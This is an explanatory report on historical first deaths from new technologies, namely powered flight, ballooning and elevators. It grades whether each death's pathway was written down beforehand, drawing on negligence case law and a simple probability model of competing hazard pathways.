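# First deaths from new technologies, and whether anyone foresaw how they would happen

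## What counts as a first death, and what counts as having foreseen it

Aeroplanes, elevators, industrial robots and self-driving cars have all had a first death, though people do not always agree on whose it was, and deaths linked to AI systems are now on record too. For each of these deaths, we can ask whether anyone had written down beforehand how it would happen. How often someone had is a rough check on a common method of dealing with danger, which is to list the things that could go wrong and guard against each of them. Safety engineers do this for chemical plants and reactors, and forecasters do it for technologies that barely exist yet.

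Checking whether anyone foresaw how a new technology would first kill someone requires two decisions that are harder than they look: which death was the first, and how closely a warning must match the event to count as foresight.

### Four words and a wet floor

A freshly mopped floor in a supermarket aisle is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. While the cleaner is fetching a warning sign, a shopper might slip, hit their head on a shelf and die. That ordered chain of events, from normal operation to a death, is a *pathway*, and a description of it written before it happens is a *scenario*. A *safeguard* is any device, rule or person meant to interrupt a pathway, such as the sign or a rule that nobody leaves a wet aisle unattended. According to IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a British beginner's guide that uses the same example, blocking off the floor makes a slip less likely,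 while cleaning up the spill removes the hazard.

Engineers use "safeguard" and "scenario" a little more broadly. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) also counts anything that reduces the consequences as a safeguard, and its definition of a scenario includes whether the safeguards worked or failed. For deaths the difference is small, because an ambulance that arrives in time to save someone has also interrupted the pathway to death.

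*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much less risky on the liner Queen Elizabeth than in a rowboat, because the ship is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero. The paper also counts awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

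Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk analysis as a *scenario list* in which every line has a probability and a consequence. Each line is a category. For example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power, had argued that the true list is infinite but any written list is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick took this objection seriously and answered it by adding one more line, "other", called the *residual category*, and asking what probability it should have.

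### The first death of what?

Which death counts as the first depends on how the technology is defined. Someone who counts gliders as aircraft will name an earlier first death in flight than someone who starts with engines. Many people would use "self-driving" for both driver assistance, where the car steers itself while a human supervises, and automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged, but each has its own first death. A broad definition will tend to lead to an early death that happened in a way already familiar from older machines, while a narrow one is more likely to lead to a death in which the new feature mattered. The definition can therefore affect whether the death seems to have been foreseen, so an honest researcher settles it before looking for warnings.

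It also matters whether the person who died was a user or a bystander. A test pilot knows that the machine may fall, and on Kaplan and Garrick's view that knowledge gives the pilot a little protection that a person in the field below lacks. The first user and the first bystander may die years apart and in quite different ways, and engineers who list dangers with the user in mind can completely miss the dangers to bystanders.

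Deaths also differ in whether the designers intended them. A weapon's designers plan for it to kill its target, so whether they foresaw the death is not in question. This is partly why people disagree about the first death by drone. Deaths in which someone uses an ordinary product to kill themselves or another person fall between intended deaths and accidents. The designer did not intend them, but a thorough list of the ways the product could kill could have included them.

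A first death is only the first on record. Earlier deaths may have gone unrecorded, or a coroner may have attributed them to another cause.

### Foresight grades

The scale below is this report's own and has no standing in law or engineering. It grades only what someone had written before the death, not what witnesses remembered afterwards, because people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

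| Grade | Written before the death | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | The safety file has no entry on falls |
| 1 | The kind of harm | "Customers may fall and hurt themselves" |
| 2 | Part of the pathway | "A customer may slip on a freshly mopped aisle" |
| 3 | The full pathway | "The cleaner leaves to fetch the sign, and a customer who has not seen the water slips and hits their head" |

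We record separately whether anyone acted on the warning. A manager who wrote the last entry but bought no signs still scores 3 for foresight and gets no credit for prevention.

The important distinction in the scale is between foreseeing the kind of harm and foreseeing the pathway. Judges have disagreed about the same distinction for decades, in cases where money depended on the answer.

### What judges expect a person to foresee

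In negligence law, careless people do not have to pay for everything that follows from their carelessness. The Privy Council set the modern limit in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an Australian appeal that lawyers call *The Wagon Mound*. The defendant's employees had spilled furnace oil into a bay, where it fouled the claimant's slipways, a minor nuisance, and then caught fire. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Under an English rule set in 1921, that would have made no difference. In the 1921 case, a falling board struck a spark in a ship's hold, the spark lit petrol vapour, and those responsible for dropping the board had to pay for the whole ship. The Privy Council rejected that rule. It held that damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should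 have foreseen", and that judges must not rely on hindsight.

That left open what a "kind" is, and two cases in 1963 pulled in opposite directions.

On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore, and the younger one tripped over it. The lamp fell down the hole and broke, some of the paraffin vaporised and ignited, and the explosion threw flames thirty feet into the air. The boy fell into the hole and was terribly burned. Any sensible workman could have foreseen a child burning himself on a spilled lamp, but the experts agreed that no one would have expected the explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the claim. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), all five judges in the House of Lords found for the boy. Lord Reid said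 that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable", and Lord Guest regarded an explosion as just one of the ways paraffin burns people.

Nine months later Lord Pearce was one of the Court of Appeal judges in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), and this time he found against the injured man. Someone in a factory had knocked a loose asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade. It sank, apparently without a splash. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted over the bystanders, including Doughty, who had only come to deliver a message. Imperial Chemical Industries later found by experiment that above 500 degrees the material gives off water, which turns to steam under the surface.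 Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years without suspecting this.

Doughty's barrister relied on the Edinburgh case, arguing that a splash that burned someone was foreseeable and that an eruption was only a bigger splash. The judges disagreed. Lord Pearce thought it "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of splashing, and Lord Justice Diplock distinguished the known risk of splashing from the unknown risk that had caused the accident. Doughty lost his £150. The case was a test case, and one of the claims that depended on the result was for a death.

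In a 1965 law-review note, *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, Brady explained the difference between the two decisions by separating the kind of injury from the kind of accident. Burns were foreseeable in both cases, so Doughty should have won if only the kind of injury mattered. On the reasoning of Lord Pearce and Lord Justice Harman, the kind of accident must also be foreseeable, though its details need not be. Brady preferred Diplock's simpler ground, that nobody had been careless about the one risk anyone knew of, and he doubted that the argument over kinds had a demonstrably correct answer. A case summary, *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, records that the Privy Council doubted the Doughty decision in 2004.

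Whether an accident counts as foreseen depends heavily on how broadly one describes it. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 2000, two teenagers were repairing an abandoned boat on council land when it fell off its prop and crushed one of them, the Law Gazette's *Tort* reported. The Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that small children might fall through rotten planks, and the boy lost. The Lords ruled for him over the same accident because they thought it foreseeable that children would "meddle with the boat at the risk of some physical injury", according to e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*.

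Suppose a safety officer had written down exactly what the judges considered foreseeable in each of the three older cases. The harbour fire would score 0, because fire would not have been on the list. The Edinburgh explosion would score 2 because, as Lord Pearce observed, most of what happened before the lamp behaved oddly was foreseeable. A 1 seems fairer for the cyanide eruption, though a generous grader might give it a 2. It was foreseeable that a cover would fall into the bath and that hot liquid would burn a bystander, but the eruption came from a chemical reaction nobody knew about, and a safeguard against splashing would have been useless against it.

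Judges ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not anybody did, but the grades are based on what somebody wrote. This difference will matter for the historical cases. An obvious danger scores 0 if nobody wrote about it, and a bizarre one scores 3 if somebody described it in full. The score doesn't depend on how likely the danger was. The boat case is a loose parallel, because the council was liable for an injury that the summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* describes as "not particularly likely".

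### Competing pathways

If the first death is missing from the list, that is much weaker evidence of a poor list than it seems, as simple arithmetic shows.

Imagine a technology that can kill through several pathways. Pathway *i* causes deaths at a constant average rate of r_i a year, and no pathway affects any other. Let R be the sum of all the rates. The chance that nobody has died by time t is then e^(−Rt), and the chance that pathway *i* kills someone in the next short interval dt is r_i dt. Multiply the two, add up over all times, and the result is the chance that pathway *i* causes the first death:

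P(pathway *i* comes first) = r_i / R

The average wait for that death is 1/R years.

For example, an analyst might list three pathways, with rates of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 deaths a year, and miss others whose rates add up to 0.04. The total is 0.08 deaths a year, so the first death takes 12.5 years to arrive on average and is as likely to come from a missed pathway as from a listed one. If the manufacturer installs safeguards because of the list and cuts the listed rates by 90 per cent, they total 0.004, while the missed pathways still total 0.04. The chance that the first death comes from a missed pathway is then 0.04 divided by 0.044, or about 91 per cent.

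| Cut in the listed rates | All pathways, deaths a year | Average wait for the first death | Chance that it is unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 12.5 years | 50% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 16.7 years | 67% |
| 90% | 0.044 | 22.7 years | 91% |
| 99% | 0.0404 | 24.8 years | 99% |

In the 90 per cent case, these safeguards cut the chance of a death on a listed pathway within ten years from 33 per cent to 4 per cent. The chance of a death on an unlisted pathway stays at 33 per cent in every case. The better the safeguards work, the more likely it is that the first death will come from an unlisted pathway and look like a failure of imagination, when it may mean that listing the other pathways helped prevent deaths there.

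An unlisted first death may also mean that the list covered only trivial pathways. If those pathways had a total rate of 0.004 and no safeguards at all, the chance that the first death would be unlisted would be the same 91 per cent. To tell these histories apart, one has to know what was on the list and what people did about it, which is why the note on action sits beside the grade. Even then, a single death is weak evidence. An unlisted first death is only 1.8 times as probable if the safeguards worked (91 per cent) as if they did nothing (50 per cent). A listed first death is stronger evidence, since it is 5.5 times as probable if the safeguards did nothing as if they worked, so the fault more likely lies in what happened after the warning.

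The formula also implies that first deaths come mostly from frequent pathways, so a record of them will contain common mishaps and almost no rare disasters. If the example, before any safeguards, also included a pathway that operates once in a thousand years and kills a thousand people, that pathway would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing the first death. Yet it would account for one expected death a year, against 0.08 from all the others combined. Kaplan and Garrick made a related objection to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that would equate a rare disaster with a common mishap.

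An early period without unlisted deaths is only weak evidence that the unlisted rate is low. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that we always have one piece of evidence about the residual category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. If it had, it would be on the list. In the example, the probability of ten years without an unlisted death is 67 per cent if the unlisted rate is 0.04 a year, and 90 per cent if it is 0.01.

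Real technologies violate these assumptions because the rates are seldom constant. If growing use raises every rate in the same proportion, each pathway's share of the total stays the same and only the waiting time changes. If the pathways age differently, the shares change too. A design fault can kill in the first week, while metal fatigue takes years, so the first death is more likely to come from the fault even if fatigue eventually kills more people.

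The assumption of independence also fails. CCPS defines common cause failure as the failure of several things from one cause, and notes that the same cause can both start an accident and disable the safeguards against it. In the supermarket example, a power cut stops a freezer, which leaks across the aisle, and also puts out the lights shoppers need to see the sign. An analyst can fix the model by adding the power cut as a separate line with its own rate, but only if they have thought of it.

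The split between listed and unlisted deaths is less firm than reporting it in decimals makes it look, because it depends on how broadly each entry on the list is worded. "Children meddling with the boat" covers a death that "small children falling through planks" leaves out, so choosing one wording over the other changes the 50 per cent figure.

The most doubtful assumption is that safeguards affect only the listed pathways, since some also reduce the risk from unlisted ones. If the manufacturer's safeguards also halve the unlisted rates, the chance of an unlisted first death falls from 91 to 83 per cent, and the average wait rises to almost 42 years. A steel lid on the cyanide bath, even if chosen for another reason, would have prevented an eruption that nobody understood. In Edinburgh, a watchman posted to stop children burning themselves on the lamps would have kept two boys away from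 an explosion that no expert expected.

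## Early flight: what the accident reports show

The first person to die in a powered aeroplane was a passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, a 26-year-old American artillery officer. On 17 September 1908 he crashed while flying with Orville Wright at Fort Myer, an army post just outside Washington, and he died in the post hospital that evening. A board of officers was on the field the next morning, and one of them, Lieutenant Frank Lahm, spent another five months on a fuller report. Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation* calls it the world's first aeroplane accident report. It survives in a file that also contains the board's finding, the witnesses' testimony and an opening article by Martin (1993), a retired officer. The Army had written down its requirements for a flying machine almost nine months before the crash, so we can compare the accident with them.

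### Four minutes and eighteen seconds

Orville was at Fort Myer to sell the Army an aeroplane, while his brother Wilbur demonstrated another in France. The U.S. Army's *Signal Corps Specification No. 486* (1907) had invited bids for a machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour. The Army would pay 10 per cent more for each mile an hour above 40, up to 44, and 10 per cent less for each one below, and it would refuse a machine slower than 36. The Wrights had bid $25,000, so each mile an hour changed the price by $2,500. Orville's first flight at Fort Myer averaged 36 miles an hour, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003).

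On September 17, 1908, Orville Wright fitted longer propellers to gain speed for the approaching official speed trial. The new ones were about nine feet across and the old ones eight feet eight inches, so each blade reached about two inches further out. Selfridge had to leave for Missouri two days later and badly wanted a flight first. High winds had kept the machine in its shed on the 15th and 16th, but by that afternoon the wind had dropped to four miles an hour.

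The two men sat in the open on the front edge of a biplane's lower wing, and two wooden propellers behind the wings pushed the plane forward. A horizontal surface in front, which the Wrights called the front rudder, raised and lowered the nose. The upright rear rudder helped to steer. Guy wires held it in place, and one passed close to the right-hand propeller.

They took off at 5.14 in the afternoon and circled the field four and a half times. Then Orville heard a light clicking behind him. He looked round, saw nothing wrong and decided to land, but the wall of Arlington Cemetery was too near, so he chose to finish his turn first. Two heavy thumps shook the machine, and a piece of propeller two and a half feet long fluttered to the ground. Orville shut off the engine. The machine descended under partial control, rocking, then pitched forward and fell almost vertically. About 25 feet from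 the ground the nose began to come up, and the machine hit at roughly 45 degrees.

Orville broke a thigh and several ribs. Selfridge fractured his skull on a wooden support or a wire and never regained consciousness. Estimates of the height at which the trouble began range from about 60 feet to Lahm's 150 feet.

### What broke first

When the Aeronautical Board met the next morning, Orville was too badly hurt to answer questions. The board had the wrecked machine, its broken propeller and several witnesses who had heard a snap and then seen the aeroplane drop. It blamed the "accidental breaking of a propeller blade" and the unavoidable loss of control that followed. Lahm signed the finding as the board's recorder.

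By February 1909 Lahm had revised his account of the order of events. The guy wire had on it the same kind of aluminium paint as the propeller, the broken piece of blade had marks from the wire, and the end of the wire had been torn out of the metal eye that fixed it to the rudder. Orville had also told him about the clicking, which came before any bang. Lahm concluded that vibration had brought the propeller and the wire together, lightly at first and then hard enough to pull the wire out and snap the blade. Octave Chanute, a veteran glider builder whom the board had consulted, first thought the wood was brittle and over-dried, but a few days later he told Lahm that the blade had probably hit the wire.

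Sergeant Daley's testimony appears to support Lahm, but the paint on the wire is better evidence. From the guardhouse porch, Daley saw the rear rudder collapse, then saw the blade fall to the ground after the machine had gone another 60 feet. That doesn't establish which broke first, because 60 feet is about a second of flight, and a piece that broke off at the moment the rudder collapsed would still have been fluttering down. The paint proves contact, but it doesn't show what caused the vibration, which Lahm did not explain.

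After the brothers had examined the wreck, Wilbur traced the accident to a lengthwise crack in one blade of the right propeller, in a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1909). The cracked blade flattened and stopped pushing, while the other blade kept pushing. The uneven load on the shaft made the propeller shake and swing out of its normal path, and the sound blade caught the wire. The wire came loose, wrapped around that blade and broke it off. The blade that fell on the field, which the board had taken for the cause, was therefore the one that had not cracked.

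| | Aeronautical Board, 1908 | Lahm, February 1909 | Wilbur Wright, June 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | A blade broke | Excessive vibration | A blade cracked lengthwise and flattened |
| How the blade met the wire | Not considered | Vibration brought them together | Lopsided thrust swung the other blade into the wire |
| What broke the blade | An accident | The blow against the wire | The loose wire, wrapped around it |
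| Why the machine fell | The broken blade made loss of control unavoidable | The rudder fell sideways and the air lifted the tail | The rudder fell sideways and then twisted when Orville moved a lever |

Wilbur's best argument, in the postscript, is that the cracked blade was still in one piece and had no mark of a blow, so the wire had not cracked it. His account also goes against his own interest, since he had tested the propellers himself and told Chanute that any responsibility was his. But he also gained from it, because it cleared his brother Orville, and he admitted he had feared that Orville had left a nut loose.

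Chanute replied in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1909) that this was the first complete statement he had received, because he had not let Orville talk about the accident in hospital. Others had worked out part of the explanation sooner. *A Defense of the Wright System of Propellers* (Brown, 1908), a letter to *Scientific American* that December, argued that the propeller was not the immediate cause.

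We still cannot tell whether the old propellers, which were two inches shorter on each side, would have cleared the wire, because none of the three accounts gives the distance between the wire and the tips of the longer blades.

Later writers have muddled the sequence. Martin credits the board with finding that a blade hit the wire, but that was Lahm's conclusion. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising Wilbur's letter, says the left propeller struck the wire, and Smithsonian magazine says the wire was attached to the front rudder. The details matter for grading because the question is whether anyone had foreseen that a damaged propeller could reach across and disable the tail.

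### A device for a safe descent

Two clauses of the Army's specification covered dangers similar to those in the accident. Clause 6 required the machine to stay under "perfect control and equilibrium" throughout a one-hour trial. Clause 9 called for "some device" that would let the machine come down safely after an "accident to the propelling machinery". Major George Squier, who wrote the specification, had flown as Orville's passenger five days before the crash.

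Clause 9 does not specify a device, but an aeroplane's wings already serve as one. When the engine stops, the pilot lowers the nose, and the machine's weight pulls it forward and down. Air keeps flowing over the wings, so they keep producing lift. The pilot gives up height to maintain speed until landing. This works as long as the pilot can keep the descent steady and steer towards open ground.

Orville shut off the engine almost as soon as the clicking began. When he found that the tail no longer steered, he twisted the wings so that one side dragged more than the other, which swung the machine round to face the field. Wilbur wrote that by then it had come down at least a third of the way without any sign of serious trouble.

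The rudder had fallen flat behind the wings, where it pushed the tail up or down instead of left or right. In a glide the air meets the machine partly from below, so it pressed on the underside of the flat rudder and lifted the tail. That tipped the nose down and made the descent steeper, which exposed the underside still more. Lahm thought this pressure grew until the machine lost its balance entirely. The Wrights blamed the moment when Orville moved a lever to level the wings. The same lever worked the tail, so it also twisted the rudder and the air caught it from beneath.

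On either account, an ordinary part of gliding to a landing caused the dive. The pilot has to descend and straighten the wings, and neither was safe with the tail in that state. Orville pulled the front rudder as far as it would go, but it acted slowly and he had very little time. Anything falling freely from 75 feet reaches the ground in just over two seconds. Orville believed that a few more feet of height would have saved them.

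This was a common cause failure, in which one cracked blade both ended the powered flight and disabled the safeguard for flying without power. The Signal Corps had covered the propelling machinery and control in separate clauses, but in the accident the damage spread from the propelling machinery to the controls through a wire. The Army also did not plan to test the safeguard. The trials it described were for speed and endurance, and no bidder had to show a safe descent with a damaged propeller.

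The accident scores 2 for foresight. Clause 9 includes the start of the pathway, an accident to the propelling machinery, and the danger at the end, an unsafe descent, but not the steps between them. Without that clause, the score would be 1, because people already knew that flyers could die in falls. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), a letter written eight months before the accident, Wilbur reckoned that it would cost the brothers thousands of dollars if the French flyer Farman "should be killed by a fall".

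The grade would rise to 3 if a note from before the crash, by either brother or an Army officer, said that a propeller could strike the tail wires. The brothers might have written one when they made the longer propellers. Wilbur's remark that they had never before had any sign of propeller trouble makes this unlikely, though people also write down dangers they have seen no sign of. The grade would fall to 1 if Squier's drafts showed that by "accident" he meant only an engine stopping, because the Army would then have foreseen a different and much less severe event.

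The day after the crash, a newspaper reported that Orville Wright had recently called his own inexperience the greatest danger, because with the new levers he had to think about movements he had once made by instinct. The report appeared too late to count as a prediction, and it concerned pilot error, which nobody blamed for the crash.

### The propeller test and the repairs

The Wrights had guarded against a propeller breaking. In the workshop they pressed on a blade near its tip, and it withstood more than twice the strain it would meet in flight. After the crash, Wilbur realized that the test had not matched flight, where the pressure spreads over the whole blade. They had pressed on a small block in the middle of the blade's hollow side, and the block had helped keep the blade from flattening and splitting.

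The test was good at finding blades that would snap but not blades that would split. A propeller that passed was safer than before, but if it did fail, it was now more likely to split than snap. In the same way, good safeguards against the listed ways a technology could kill leave the first death to come from an unlisted one. Wilbur thought he should have put the engine's full power through a single propeller, which would have overstrained it in the way flight does.

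The brothers built propellers that were heavier at the weak point and strengthened the hollow side with canvas so that the blades would not split. They also braced the supports of the propeller shafts so that, as Wilbur put it, "no amount of vibration" could bring the blades into the tail wires. The canvas dealt with the fault they had found. The bracing was more useful because it protected the tail whatever made a propeller shake, including causes that nobody had thought of. Martin regards the redesign as the beginning of the flight safety programme.

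Orville returned to Fort Myer in June 1909. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he flew for an hour and twelve minutes with Lahm as his passenger on 27 July, and averaged 42.58 miles an hour with another officer aboard on 30 July. The Army accepted the airplane on 2 August.

### A fire under the hydrogen

If balloons count as aircraft, the first deaths came more than a century earlier, and they look as if everyone had foreseen them. On 15 June 1785 Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, who had been one of the first people to fly in 1783, set off with Pierre Romain from the French coast for England. Their balloon climbed, made almost no progress towards the sea, and fell, killing both men.

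Pilâtre's balloon was a new design that combined hydrogen and hot air. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series about the history of invention, explains the reasoning. A hydrogen balloon cannot climb again once it has used up its gas. A hot-air balloon can go up and down as the pilot tends the fire, but it needs a much larger bag and, for a long journey, a heavy load of fuel. Pilâtre used a hydrogen bag not quite big enough to lift the load and hung a smaller hot-air bag underneath, so that a modest fire could provide the rest of the lift. This put a fire beneath a large bag of flammable gas.

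Pilâtre's friend Professor Charles reportedly told him that he was "putting a chafing-dish under a barrel of gunpowder". A chafing-dish is a pan of hot coals. Pilâtre already knew the danger, since his party trick, according to Guinness World Records' *How did burning shoes and flying sheep lead to the first hot-air balloon*, was to breathe in flammable gas and blow fire out of his nose. As the flight approached, he grew more and more afraid. He made his will and insisted that Romain make one too.

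If the fire lit the hydrogen, this forecast was about as complete as a forecast can be. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *hydrogen montgolfier balloon incident*, an entry in a European database of hydrogen accidents, attributes the accident to ignition and to a design that did not account for a strong ignition source. The Aviation Safety Network, which also collects accident records, instead reports that the valve for releasing hydrogen stuck open and the balloon fell from 1,500 metres. Its entry does not mention fire.

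Neither entry is good evidence, since both were compiled some two centuries later and the hydrogen database puts the accident in the United Kingdom, which the balloon never reached. A Victorian magazine writer reported that people watching through telescopes had said the hydrogen valve was not secure. The writer also suspected that Pilâtre, a ruined man, had set fire to the balloon on purpose, but admitted this was only a suspicion. Both an open valve and a fire could have been involved.

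The grade depends on whether the hydrogen caught fire and whether Charles put his warning in writing before the flight, and neither is settled here. If both are true, the case scores 3, because his one sentence mentions the flame, the gas and the explosion. But only writing from before the death counts, and the sentence quoted above comes from that Victorian magazine, so it adds nothing to the grade yet. A letter or newspaper from the spring of 1785 containing the warning would change that. Until one turns up, the grade rests on the will, which shows that Pilâtre thought the flight might kill him and is worth 1 at most. If the valve stuck, the grade stays at 1 even with a letter from Charles, because he warned of fire, which is a different pathway.

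Whatever the cause, Pilâtre had reasons to ignore Charles. Confidence in the design had helped him get government money, and he could not have removed the fire without giving up the idea. The Wrights, by contrast, could fix their machine with canvas and some extra bracing.

### A warning about speed

In 1905, three years before Selfridge's death, a pilot called Maloney rode a glider up beneath a balloon, cut loose, tried a steep dive and fell to his death. The cause is as disputed as in Selfridge's case, but there is better written evidence of a warning. In a letter that August, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), Wilbur mentioned an article, written before the accident, in which the glider's designer, Montgomery, said he had been warning the operator against high speed.

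In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905), Chanute passed on a secondhand account from three Jesuits who were there. A rope hanging from the balloon had broken a small strut as the glider came away, they said, and the rear wings collapsed in the dive. Wilbur did not believe it. He replied in November, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), that by all accounts the glider had somersaulted forward several times before the wings gave way. He suspected the arrangement of the wings or a fault in the device that moved the tail.

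The warning scores 2 if Wilbur's explanation is right, because the dive exposed a weakness in the machine and Montgomery had told the pilot to keep the speed down. It scores a weaker 2 if the Jesuits' explanation is right, because speed still mattered but nobody had written about the rope. The grade could rise to 3 if the article also describes what would happen at high speed.

Montgomery had at least told the pilot, Maloney, what he knew. Kaplan and Garrick would count Maloney's awareness of the danger as a safeguard, but it worked only if he chose not to dive. By September, Chanute had heard that Montgomery was building another glider and that promoters were offering him money to exhibit it.

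## Elevators: what engineering histories and newspapers show

Nobody can say who first died in an elevator. Hoists are some two thousand years older than the passenger elevator, and American Heritage's *All Safe Gentlemen All Safe* mentions twelve large ones that raised gladiators and caged animals to the floor of the Colosseum. By 1804, a cotton mill at Belper, in the English Midlands, had a belt-driven platform for goods and workers. Few people outside the firm took much notice when such hoists killed workers, according to EBSCO's *First Passenger Elevator*, because they thought workers had accepted the risk with the job. New York City's health department began publishing elevator deaths in 1870, but no American agency kept national figures before 1920, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*.

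Lee Gray, an architectural historian who has written more than 200 articles on elevators, dates the earliest death in his *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* to April 1857. The Manchester architect Hugh Baines had fitted a warehouse lift with a device to stop it falling if the rope broke. To test the device, he and three other people rode to the top floor, and someone disconnected the ropes. The device failed, the car fell 60 feet, and one of the four died.

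If mine cages count as elevators, there were earlier deaths. Rosin's *The Other Otis Legend* quotes figures from 1848 for the mines of Wales and eight English counties, where broken ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths.

### The broken rope

The danger people had in mind was a falling car, and the American mechanic Elisha Otis became famous for guarding against it. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, he stood on a raised platform while someone cut the rope, and the platform stayed up.

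The hoisting rope on Otis's platform pulled on a stiff steel spring, like the ones under a wagon. While the platform hung from the rope, its weight kept the spring bent and the catches at the spring's ends drawn in. If the rope went slack, the spring straightened and drove the catches into toothed racks on the guides at either side. This worked whether the rope had snapped or come unfastened, and nobody had to notice the danger. *Scientific American* reported that with the rope gone "no injury or accident can possibly occur", as the magazine recalled in *Hold the Elevator*.

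Before Otis, George Prior designed a catch like his for mines in 1807, and Edward Fourdrinier patented another in 1847. Fourdrinier stood on a loaded basket over a mine shaft and had the rope cut. In 1852 two miners fell down a shaft near Belper in a cage fitted with Fourdrinier's device. Nobody could tell whether the device or the flexible timbers around it were at fault.

On 1 February 1861 an Otis elevator in a New York factory killed an employee. Workers had just replaced the rope and had not secured it properly. It came loose as the loaded platform started down from the fifth floor, and the safety catch did not engage until the second. If each storey was 12 feet high, a platform in free fall would have reached 33 miles an hour over that distance, so the stop alone could have been deadly. Otis found that the framework had been knocked out of shape, which kept the spring from working.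 He added that he had "never warranted elevators to be perfectly safe".

Another inventor, Albert Betteley, had described much of this two years earlier. In his 1859 patent for a cushion of air at the bottom of the shaft, he wrote that a catch might not be enough, because friction could keep a broken rope tight for a while, and by the time the catches came out the car would be moving fast enough to wreck them. In 1861 the catch did act late, though for a different reason, and it held. The 1861 accident therefore scores a strong 2 on the foresight scale. The Manchester death also scores 2, because Baines's own 1856 patent described a car falling down the shaft and endangering life, but not a catch that failed. A printed report of the mine accident from before April 1857 would raise the Manchester score to 3, since it would have described a failed catch as well.

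Otis's son Charles patented a better trigger in 1865, a governor that applied a brake if the car went too fast, whether or not the rope was slack.

### Doors, gates and open shafts

Nazaire Struelens, an owner of the New York factory, was injured in the February accident. In March he reached for the rope that controlled the elevator, slipped, and fell to his death down the unguarded shaft.

His second accident was the more typical one. Gray collected more than 1,000 descriptions of accidents from New York, Massachusetts and Chicago for Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019). Most happened in factories and warehouses. People fell into open shafts, or the platform crushed them against a floor as it passed. They jumped on and off moving platforms to save time. Mechanical failures, usually broken ropes, were rare, as would be expected if the catches were preventing deaths.

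Oakes and Dickinson, two engineers at the US Bureau of Standards, gathered accident figures from states, cities and press-clipping agencies for *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (1921). About a third of the accidents were falls down the shaft. Interlocks keep a car from moving while a door is open and keep the door locked while the car is elsewhere. Oakes and Dickinson estimated that well-designed ones might prevent 73.8 per cent of the deaths. The clippings alone covered 971 deaths between January 1913 and July 1918, and the true total was probably higher because newspapers miss some deaths.

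Gray attributes most of the accidents to human error, and many of the original reports used the word "carelessness". Oakes and Dickinson's estimate implies that a lock could have saved most of the victims anyway. The explanation that seemed right could depend on how a death was recorded. When Frank Parkhurst died in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906, the coroner's office recorded that he had tried to board "before gates closed", which suggests impatience. A newspaper's account suggests instead that the doors misled him. It reported that he saw the automatic doors half open on the seventh floor and stepped through while the car was on the sixth. He fell onto the car's roof, rolled to the side and was crushed against the wall.

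Builders and inventors had known about the main dangers for decades.

| Pathway | In print by | What the source described |
|---|---|---|
| Someone falls into the shaft | 1819 | Gates at the Belper mill that opened only when the cage was level with the floor |
| The car runs past the top or bottom landing | 1835 | Stops on the control rope of the same hoist |
| Someone leaves a shaft door open and a worker falls in | 1854 | Daniel Tallcot's patent for hatches that the platform opened and closed as it passed |
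| The car traps a passenger against the shaft wall | 1859 | Otis Tufts's patent for a hotel elevator with doors on the car |

Betteley also patented an interlock in 1859. Struelens's fall scores 2 because Tallcot had described workers falling down unprotected shafts, though not a man reaching for the control rope. Parkhurst's also scores 2, and the warning came more than 40 years before the death, which left plenty of time to act on it.

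The evidence about insurers is later. Insurers sat with the Otis company and the elevator constructors' union on the committees that began drafting California's safety rules in 1915, according to Elevator World's *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918*. One of the largest accident insurers gave the Bureau of Standards a list of everyone who tripped in 1919 while entering or leaving an elevator it insured. More of them tripped when the car floor was within three inches of the landing's level than when the gap was bigger. Oakes and Dickinson compared this with pavements, where people trip over a slight bump but almost never over a kerb. A lock that kept the door shut until the car was within three inches would not have prevented most of these accidents.

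### Guards that hurt people

Some safeguards against falls led to other injuries. From the early 1880s, factories covered the holes in their floors with hatches that opened as the platform came through. Workers got used to walking across the closed hatches, and sometimes one began to rise under their feet, which could throw them into the shaft or trap them against a wall.

Gates came next, but they usually covered only the lower half of the opening. Workers leaned over them to look down for the elevator, and it struck them from above. In 1888 Frank Sessions heard water running in the shaft at a casket factory in Worcester, Massachusetts, and leaned over to look. The descending platform forced his neck into a 1⅝-inch gap between its edge and the gate's top rail. He survived because the gate was a light wooden frame with a space for his head. Police described the elevator in their report as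 "amply guarded".

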